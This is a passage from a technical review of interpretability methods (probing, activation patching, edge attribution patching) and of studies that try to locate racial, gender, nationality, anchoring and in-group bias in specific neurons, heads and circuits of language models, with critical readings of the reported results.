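To find out whether the neurons affect answers, Hu and colleagues asked each model to choose a patient's race from a note with only indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The other models made far fewer mistakes. The researchers then changed the activation a of each selected neuron to

a′ = −k|a|

with k set to 5, 10 or 20. This flips the sign of positive activations and makes negative ones more negative. With k = 5, an activation of 6 becomes −30, so the neuron pushes strongly against the tokens it used to promote. That is a much bigger change than switching the neuron off.

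The table gives the results of reversing the direct-cue neurons with k = 5. The percentages cover only notes on which the model had made its most common error.

| Model | Most common error | Number of errors | Correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labelled Asian | 27 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labelled Black | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labelled Asian | 395 | about 80% |

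The original wrong label disappeared from these notes in all three models. Reversing the indirect-cue neurons corrected fewer answers and left some of the original errors in place. Larger values of k could make the model give invalid answers. At k = 20, 63% of Qwen's answers were not one of the three options.

These results are weaker than they look. Every patient in the table is White, so a model that always answered "White" would score 100%. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the same change doesn't alter correct answers about Asian and Black patients. The model also has to name a group in this task, and the direct-cue neurons promote group names just before the output. Making the word "Asian" very improbable will naturally stop a model from answering "Asian". It's unclear whether the same neurons would matter for a diagnosis or a hiring decision, and Hu and colleagues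 list the lack of tests on other clinical tasks as a limitation.

The activations also provide little evidence that these neurons caused the errors. Qwen's direct Asian neurons had an average activation of 5.85 on White patients whom the model labelled Asian, but 6.04 on White patients it labelled correctly. In Llama, the direct Asian neurons averaged −0.59 on the misclassified notes, so on average they already made the answer "Asian" less likely, and the intervention strengthened that effect. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that they produced the bias.

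Hu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to race is distributed across many parts of the model. They found many neurons with different associations, and part of the bias remained when they reversed the indirect-cue neurons. They suggest that other parts of the network compensate, since several can respond to the same broad cue. In Llama, the indirect Asian neurons were also more active than the direct ones but affected the answers less.

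This is good evidence that the selected neurons aren't the whole mechanism, but weaker evidence that the rest is spread widely. The search covered only MLP neurons in the last four layers and kept only those with recognisable word lists, so the remaining bias could depend on a few attention heads or on earlier layers. Van Koevering and Field found that swapping activations between their two writing styles had the most effect in the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 3B, which a search of the last four layers would miss.

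### When a probe finds information the model doesn't use

The standard objection to probing is that the model may not use the information the probe reads. The probe may also have learned the task itself, rather than reading an answer the model already represents. Given enough examples, it could memorise that "Tamika" goes with one label and "Todd" with another, using activations that only identify the name.

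Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label each word has. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

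A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is the main argument for simple probes. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected its accuracy on the real task.

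Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Accuracy on a control task depends partly on the model's activations, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across examples and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results from this check for models trained on small artificial tasks. On a task with two equally likely answers, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy,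 while those trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

None of these checks can show that the model uses the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials that the model had got wrong. In one setting with about 50 possible answers, the probe recovered the correct one 73.9% of the time, so the information had reached the last layer even though the model gave a different answer.

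Van Koevering and Field describe a similar case involving gender. They added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. A probe identified the name's gender with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses. Prompts written in a style more common among women, however, generally got simpler and less formal responses. The comparison is imperfect because the response results appear to come from GPT-4, while the probe used activations from Llama.

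Information that has no effect on one task may still affect another. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that tests of models' outputs underestimated the demographic associations in their internal representations, and that these representations influenced results in other tasks. A probe can therefore give researchers a reason to test more behaviours, even when the first test finds no bias.

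The best reply to the objection is to follow the probe with a causal test. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction of their truth probe from the activations, 18.1% of the model's answers flipped, far more than when they removed random features. This is evidence that the direction affects answers, though most answers stayed the same without it. Researchers can also use activation patching, which doesn't require a probe.

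## Finding the components that cause an answer

Researchers use activation patching to test whether part of a model affects an answer. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't directly show what the activation represents.

### Three runs

In the clean run, researchers give the model the original prompt and save its activations. In the corrupted run, they give it the altered prompt and record the output. In the patched run, they use the altered prompt again but replace one activation, such as one attention head's output at one token, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes every later layer as usual with that replacement in place.

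To compare components, researchers express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

normalised indirect effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50 for Tamika Williams (clean) and 0.10 for Todd Baker (corrupted). Researchers copy one head's output at "Answer:" from the Williams run into the Baker run, and the probability rises to 0.40. The effect is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75, so copying this head's output recovers three quarters of the gap. The formula also works with logit differences.

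The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1. If one head only passes on what an earlier head computed, both could score 0.75. The formula is also unstable when the prompts give similar answers, which is common in bias studies. With a clean value of 0.31 and a corrupted value of 0.30, a shift of 0.02 counts as an effect of 2.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit differences can give false positives. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and appear to restore the right answer. Researchers can catch this by checking the two answers' logits separately.

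### Restoring an activation or breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer, while restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

These tests can give different results. Suppose a neuron raises "Yes" only when one head has copied the first name and another has copied the surname. Restoring either head alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one removes the effect. If instead either head is enough to activate the neuron, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both heads.

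Real models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so breaking an important head can reveal less than a third of its contribution.

Restoring a late component can bring back the answer even if the important computation happened many layers earlier, because the component's saved activation already reflects all the earlier steps of the clean run. Researchers can narrow down where that computation happened with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to one other component.

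In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied points in a written chain of reasoning where the model has to choose a premise, stop choosing premises or pick a rule. For each choice, patching about 3% of the attention heads from a clean run into a corrupted one restored most of the clean behaviour, and corrupting the same heads in a clean run largely removed it. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone. The heads that read the relevant facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out.

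### Gender bias in GPT-2

Researchers have used patching to study bias since 2020. That year, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues adapted a method from causal inference in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their medical example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, a "mediator" with its own effect on health. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and GPT-2's answer.

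After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron its value from the "man" run. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

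Researchers tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replacing "she" with "he". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

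The effect was concentrated in a small group of heads, but many of the other 134 heads reduced it. The small group can match the total effect partly because it leaves out the heads that reduce it.

Vig and colleagues also found that the separate effects of GPT-2 small's neurons added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. Part of the difference may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1.04^100 ≈ 50, even if no neuron changed another's contribution to the logits. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures.

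### From one pass per component to three passes

Each patch requires its own forward pass. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 32-layer model with a 20-token prompt takes 32 × 20 = 640 passes, in addition to the clean and corrupted runs. If each layer has 32 heads, patching every head at every position takes 20,480 passes. These counts are for one prompt pair, and researchers normally average over hundreds of pairs.

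Connections, or edges, are even more numerous. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible single-neuron patches at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it from a standard approximation in calculus, the first-order Taylor expansion. Let L be the measured output, such as the logit difference, and e the activation that an edge carries. Then

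L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient ∂L/∂e comes from the clean run. Subtracting L(e_clean) gives the estimated effect of corrupting the edge:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

A forward pass on each prompt gives the differences for all edges, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. This works because each component's input is the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream. An edge from one head to another carries the first head's output, and all edges into the second head's input share the same gradient at that input.

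For example, if corruption changes a head's output by (0.2, −0.5) and the gradients are (3, 1), the score is 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so corrupting that edge should raise the logit difference by about 0.1. Researchers rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top ones as a candidate circuit.

### When the approximation fails

Patching can make changes too large for a gradient to predict accurately. Syed and colleagues compared their gradient estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. The method still recovered hand-mapped circuits well. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the size of their effects accurately.

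Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the method misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and the gradient is almost zero. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and one token's score is higher by 10. That token gets 99.995% of the weight. If corruption lowers the gap by 12, the token's weight falls to about 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, but the linear estimate is a drop of 0.05 percentage points.

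The other is cancellation. A component might add 5.0 to the logit difference directly and subtract 4.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the subtracted amount is 4% too large, the component's score falls to about 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking.

The choice of measure can also make the method useless. Some researchers measure the distance between the patched output distribution and the clean one. That distance is smallest in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

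Hanna and colleagues reduce these errors by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The resulting method, EAP-IG, blends the prompts' token embeddings in m steps:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ (∂L/∂e at step k)

At step k, the input is the corrupted embedding plus k/m of the difference between the clean and corrupted embeddings. The method uses m = 5, so it needs several times as many passes as the basic version but still far fewer than patching each edge. In the attention example, if the score gap changes evenly along the path, five steps give an estimated drop of 0.72, which is much closer to the true 0.88.

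The researchers tested each circuit's faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside it and measuring how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted results the circuit preserved. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits found by the basic method failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, but those found by EAP-IG did not. On a gender-bias task built from the nurse example, both methods reached a faithfulness above 0.8, though true patching did better for circuits of up to 500 edges. On the task of naming an indirect object, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 0.8.

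Gradient scores are therefore best for choosing which components to test. Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the highest-ranked components, which removes false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for any that the ranking missed.

### Anchoring in four models

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used these methods to study how an irrelevant number affects a model's choice. They took 100 factual questions with numerical answers and gave each one nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. Before each question, they put an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced the number in that sentence with a string of Xs of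 the same token length. With four orderings of the options, this gave 400 prompt pairs for each type of anchor.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. Owusu and colleagues measured the competition between the two relevant options:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Adding an anchor lowered m on average in all four models. The drop ranged from 0.12 for the Llama base model with low anchors to 7.10 for the instruction-tuned Qwen with high anchors. For high anchors, changes in m correlated well with shifts in the model's average estimate across all nine options in the base models (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.75), but the correlation was only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama. That model's high-anchor circuit may therefore reveal less about anchoring as a whole.

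To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept its activations inside the circuit and replaced all others with activations from the anchored run. They repeated this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and calculated the area under the faithfulness curve, a metric from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. EAP-IG, which ranks connections, scored between 0.915 and 0.971, while methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. They conclude that connections describe the effect better than isolated "biased" components do.

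The area score is less impressive than it sounds. Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33, because any circuit recovers the full effect once it includes every edge. Circuits with more than 5% of the edges also make up 95% of the range of sizes that the score covers. The table shows the results for circuits with 5% of the edges, where 1 means the circuit recovers the whole gap between the anchored and control prompts. "Sibling" means the other version of the same model, and the last two columns show results for circuits found under different conditions.

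| Model | Anchor | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Sibling's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen instruct | Low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base | Low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama instruct | Low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base | High | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen instruct | High | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base | High | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
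| Llama instruct | High | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Random circuits of this size recovered essentially nothing, so even the weaker results are meaningful.

Within each model, the low- and high-anchor circuits shared about two thirds of their edges. Each circuit worked well on the other type of anchor, with area scores of 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests a model uses much of the same circuitry whether the anchor pulls its answer up or down. The instruction-tuned Qwen is a partial exception at 5%. Its low-anchor circuit recovered less than half of the high-anchor effect, while its high-anchor circuit overshot the low-anchor effect by 74%. The area score caps values at 1, so the overshoot counts as perfect recovery.

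Base and instruction-tuned versions shared nearly as many edges (64% to 66%), but their small circuits transferred less reliably for low anchors. The Qwen base model's recovery fell from 0.917 to 0.291 when tested with the instruction-tuned version's circuit. Transfer was often much better for high anchors, and the Llama base model did better with the instruction-tuned version's circuit than with its own. Instruction tuning probably changes which connections matter most without creating an entirely new mechanism. Researchers who find a circuit in a base model still need to test it in the version people use.

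The important edges also started in different layers in the two families, mostly the middle and later layers in Qwen and earlier ones in Llama.

These circuits may not be specific to anchoring. The anchor appears in the slot-machine sentence and again among the options, so a model could favour that option by matching a repeated number, much as an induction circuit copies a repeated name. Checking whether options close to the anchor also become more probable would help separate anchoring from number matching. The results also depend on the question format. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, 66% of questions showed the expected shift for both anchors when there were nine options, but only 2% did when there were two. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to open-ended estimates.

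### Circuits that change with the prompt

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging scores over a dataset, then report it as the model's circuit for the task. But a model may use different components on prompts that people consider equivalent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits for prompts with the same template overlapped substantially, while those for different templates barely overlapped.

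In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards to find the earlier outputs that made each attention head attend where it did. It needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. On the task of naming an indirect object, the circuits formed distinct clusters. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while those in Pythia, another small model, were more sensitive to changes in wording. Heads also received different signals in different clusters, so the same head could help find the name in more than one way.

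Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats circuits as stable structures in the weights, with the same components recalling capitals whether the question is about France or Germany. This view is compatible with Franco and colleagues' results if different prompts activate different parts of a fixed network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the stronger point that a circuit found on one set of inputs can still work on prompts used to find another.

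To learn whether two circuits can do each other's tasks, researchers need to run each circuit on the other's prompts, because comparing lists of components isn't enough. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country from its capital with the circuit for naming a word's category. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

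The results also depend on whether circuits are made of whole components or individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific to their task, and removing them often hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but much less consistent.

An averaged circuit can describe a process that doesn't happen on any single prompt. Suppose a hiring model uses head A for half of the résumés and head B for the rest, and each head accounts for the whole name effect when the model uses it. On average, each head accounts for half the effect, which makes it look as if both contribute on every résumé. Averaging can also cancel out opposite effects, as it can with bias scores. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do, prevents this cancellation but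 hides the direction of the effect.

Averaged faithfulness has the same weakness. Owusu and colleagues calculate it from the mean logit difference over all prompts. A circuit that recovers 180% of the gap on one prompt and 20% on another therefore gets a perfect score of 1 if the two gaps are the same size.

Some of the most successful methods may favour components that behave consistently. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a circuit-finding competition, highlights methods that combine several rankings or filter out components whose contributions are unstable. This probably removes noise, but it could also remove a component that matters a great deal on a few prompts. In hiring, those prompts could contain the borderline résumés where the name changes the decision.

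A safer approach is to find circuits separately for each template, group the prompts whose circuits also work for each other, and report both the mean and the spread of faithfulness across prompts. Testing a circuit on templates left out of the search then shows whether it contributes to the decision across different wordings or only for one wording.

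## Where social bias has been located, and how well the findings hold

Two research groups have looked for social bias in some of the same models using edge attribution patching, which ranks a model's connections by their estimated effect. Both concluded that a small share of the connections accounts for most of the bias, but they found those connections in different layers.

### Us-versus-them bias in four models

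Prama and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They used 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", with "they" in the outgroup versions. They corrupted the prompts by either replacing the identity with "abc" or swapping the pronoun. Their main score, L₁, was the probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones.

The researchers kept the 30 top-ranked edges, removed the rest, and measured the gap between the full model's score and the remaining circuit's score. The gap is hard to interpret without the full model's score, so this table gives both for the "abc" prompts. The last column assumes that the circuit scored lower than the full model.

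| Model | Prompts | Full score | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ingroup | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% |
| GPT-2 Large | Ingroup | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | Ingroup | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% |
| Llama-3 8B | Ingroup | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% |
| GPT-2 Small | Outgroup | 0.293 | 0.203 | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | Outgroup | 0.289 | 0.220 | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | Outgroup | 0.246 | 0.209 | 15% |
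| Llama-3 8B | Outgroup | 0.267 | 0.190 | 29% |

Prama and colleagues say the circuits recover a substantial portion of the bias, but every circuit loses most of the full model's bias score. They rank Llama-2's ingroup circuit first because it has the smallest gap between its score and the full model's. However, Llama-2 also has the smallest full score, and its circuit ranks third by the share of that score it keeps. The 30 edges in a circuit are only 0.09% of the 32,491 in GPT-2 Small and less than 0.006% of those in the other models, so even 14% of the score may be far more than 30 random edges would keep.

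It isn't entirely clear what these circuits do. When "abc" replaces "liberals", the clean and corrupted prompts differ in identity but not in pronoun, so the edges may show how an identity affects the model's positivity rather than how "we" differs from "they". The full scores are also odd, because outgroup prompts score higher than ingroup prompts in all four models. A higher score should mean more positive words, so this is the reverse of the expected bias. Prama and colleagues may have flipped the sign for outgroup prompts, although elsewhere they treat a lower outgroup score as more negative.

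Longer outputs do show the expected bias. Prama and colleagues generated 30-token continuations for 75 matched pairs of prompts per model, and average sentiment was 0.057 to 0.108 higher in the ingroup texts. The difference was statistically significant in each model, but smaller than the standard deviations among individual texts, which were 0.12 to 0.15.

### Nationality and gender bias in three models

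In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen looked for two other biases, by nationality and by gender, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B. They tested 224 nationalities with prompts like "Afghan people are so" and ran a sentiment classifier on each of the ten most likely next words. For gender, they put 320 professions into sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and checked whether the model predicted male or female words. Their corrupted prompts used either a nonsense word or a word the models showed little bias about ("Emirati" for nationality and "broadcaster" for profession).

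The table compares the layers where each study found most of its top-ranked edges, numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Prama and colleagues | Chandna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | From about 4, peak at 8–9 | 2–6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | From about 18, peak at 25 | 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 16–23, peak at 20 | 0–11, 30 and 31 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 14–23 and 28–31 | Not studied |

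The two sets of layers for Llama-2 don't overlap. The models may handle these biases in different places, but the studies also used different prompts, scores and rules for corrupting the text. Prama and colleagues count 542,257 edges in Llama-2, while Chandna and colleagues count 1,592,881. The layers in the last column make up nearly half of Llama-2, so the bias is "localised" only in a loose sense.

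Some of the top edges don't look specific to bias. For nationality in GPT-2 Small, the highest-ranked edge runs from the last MLP layer to the output, and for gender it runs from the input to the first MLP layer. Almost any prediction probably depends on these edges.

### Does the circuit work alone?

Edge attribution patching always produces a ranking of edges, even for a behaviour with no compact mechanism. Researchers therefore need to test whether the circuit they found works on its own, whether it outperforms an equal number of random edges, and whether removing it damages other abilities. They should also check that the circuit remains when prompts are reworded or the model is fine-tuned.

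The 30-edge circuits do poorly on the first test, keeping 14% to 39% of the score. Chandna and colleagues report gaps without the matching full scores, so their results are hard to judge. One gap, for gender in Llama-2, is 1.33. Two totals of probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the scores must be on some other scale.

Researchers can also remove edges in order of rank and see how quickly the bias disappears. Chandna and colleagues had to remove up to 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large, to cut the bias score by 90%, which is too many edges to call a small circuit. Prama and colleagues report a 90% drop after removing only 5% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. However, they appear to have measured the drop in the attribution score, which falls quickly when the edges with the highest attribution are removed first. When they changed the top 5% of edges in GPT-2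 Small, the bias itself fell by 5.7%.

### Random edges and damage to other abilities

Prama and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 1% of edges with those from a corrupted prompt, then did the same for an equal number of edges drawn at random from highly active ones. This makes the comparison stricter than drawing from all edges would.

They also ran three tests of general ability. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation. WikiText-2 uses perplexity to measure how well the model predicts Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

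| Model | Edges changed | Bias | CoLA | HellaSwag | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top 1% | −3.2% | −9.3% | −7.0% | +440 |
| GPT-2 Small | Random | −1.6% | −13.0% | −5.5% | +1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | Top 1% | −14.8% | −12.3% | −23.7% | +2,020 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | −5.7% | −15.8% | −29.0% | +1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | Top 1% | −26.4% | −18.2% | −64.2% | +6,256 |
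| Llama-2 7B | Random | −6.3% | −16.4% | −65.6% | +8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | Top 1% | −35.6% | −20.7% | −54.0% | +101,349 |
| Llama-3 8B | Random | −9.9% | −19.0% | −50.4% | +303,301 |

The top-ranked edges reduced bias two to four times as much as the random ones, so the ranking does contain information about the bias. But perplexity also rose by 101,349, which leaves Llama-3 close to useless at predicting text. If the model gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, its perplexity would be 128,256.

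A model this badly damaged might score lower on bias just because it no longer predicts ordinary words. That can't be the whole explanation, since the random edges raised perplexity more and reduced bias less.

Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias edges are entangled with general language ability, but the comparison with random edges makes this conclusion less convincing. Across all four models and three thresholds (1%, 5% and 10%), changing random edges did more damage than changing top-ranked ones in 8 of 12 comparisons on CoLA, 7 of 12 on HellaSwag and all 12 on WikiText-2. So the bias edges don't seem unusually important for language. Replacing thousands of active edges at once may be too crude a way to tell whether bias and language ability are separable.

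Chandna and colleagues changed the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They measured the effects on CoLA and on recognising names of people, places and organisations in text. The table shows the results for both wordings of each prompt.

| Model | Bias and wording | Bias | CoLA | Name recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality, first | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
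| GPT-2 Small | Nationality, second | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender, first | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender, second | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, first | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, second | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | Gender, first | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Gender, second | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
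| Llama-2 7B | Nationality, first | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 7B | Nationality, second | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2 7B | Gender, first | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | Gender, second | −25.0% | −7.1% | −3.9% |

The most encouraging result is the 35.4% reduction in bias in Llama-2 with almost no damage. But the procedure isn't reliable, because in GPT-2 Large it increased nationality bias with one wording and cut it by 71.3% with the other. Without a random-edge control, we also can't tell how much of any reduction came from choosing the right edges.

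### Rewording and fine-tuning

The second nationality prompt only adds "As expected," to the start of the first, which barely changes the meaning, but the top edges for the two versions hardly overlapped. The second gender prompt changes the meaning much more, replacing a mistake that everyone scolded with a miracle that everyone praised, yet its top edges overlapped substantially with the first prompt's. This is probably because the two gender sentences share the same structure almost word for word, and the circuits depend more on structure than on meaning.

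The bias itself also changed with the wording. Adding "As expected," to the prompt raised the number of nationalities for which GPT-2 Small leaned positive from 92 to 141, out of 224. In GPT-2 Large, the number fell from 139 to 69. Some of the change in the circuits may therefore reflect a real change in behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes from this kind of result that researchers may never find a circuit that covers all the countless ways people can phrase a task.

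To test the effect of fine-tuning, Prama and colleagues trained each model further on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to their prompts, and checked how many of the top 300 edges stayed the same. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its ingroup edges, Llama-3 about half, and Llama-2 only 2%. When they instead fine-tuned the models to reduce us-versus-them bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its edges. Llama-3 kept none of its ingroup edges, but it kept 84% of the edges in a circuit for both kinds of prompt combined. Chandna and colleagues likewise found noticeable changes after training on Shakespeare, even though the bias stayed the same.

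These figures need a baseline, because circuits can change even when the model doesn't. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that when researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts, two circuits shared an average of 56% of all the edges found in either. For circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of each circuit's edges were also in the other. By this rough standard, 92% is no evidence of change and 50% is weak evidence, but 2% is far too low to be noise. Prama and colleagues compared their overlap between ingroup and outgroup edges with that of random sets, which would share less than 1%. For fine-tuning, the better comparison is a second search on the same model with fresh prompts.

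A better ranking method can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance* proposes a variant of EAP-IG. Instead of giving the gradient at each step equal weight, it weights each one by how far the edge's activation moved in that step:

score = Σₖ (∂L/∂e at step k) · (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ)

Here L is the measured output and eₖ is the edge's activation at step k. Circuits from this method were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG and at least as stable when the prompts changed.

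### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit could pass all these tests and still be only one of many that do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal in language models.

They used a method that gives every edge a switch and learns which switches to leave on. After finding one circuit, R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

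loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap with R

The λ values set the weight of each term. The fidelity term rewards correct answers, the sparsity term favours fewer edges, and the completeness term favours circuits that leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. The researchers test a circuit by setting all other edges to zero. This is stricter than filling those edges with activations from a corrupted prompt, because the activations may still contain useful information.

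In GPT-2 Small, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges each got every answer right on the task of naming an indirect object. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits. That is roughly twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

The penalty explains part of this result. Without it, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. But the results of standard methods also varied. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed. Another method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time, and its result depended on the order in which it checked the attention heads.

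One objection is that the circuits might use the same components and differ only in how they connect them. The two circuits did share 64% of their components. But they contained 68% and 73% of all the components in the model, and random sets of those sizes would share about 54%. The 64% overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism.

There is better evidence for a small common core. The circuits from 20 searches with the penalty covered 7,382 edges in total, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head, then to the output. This chain alone reached 86.7% accuracy.

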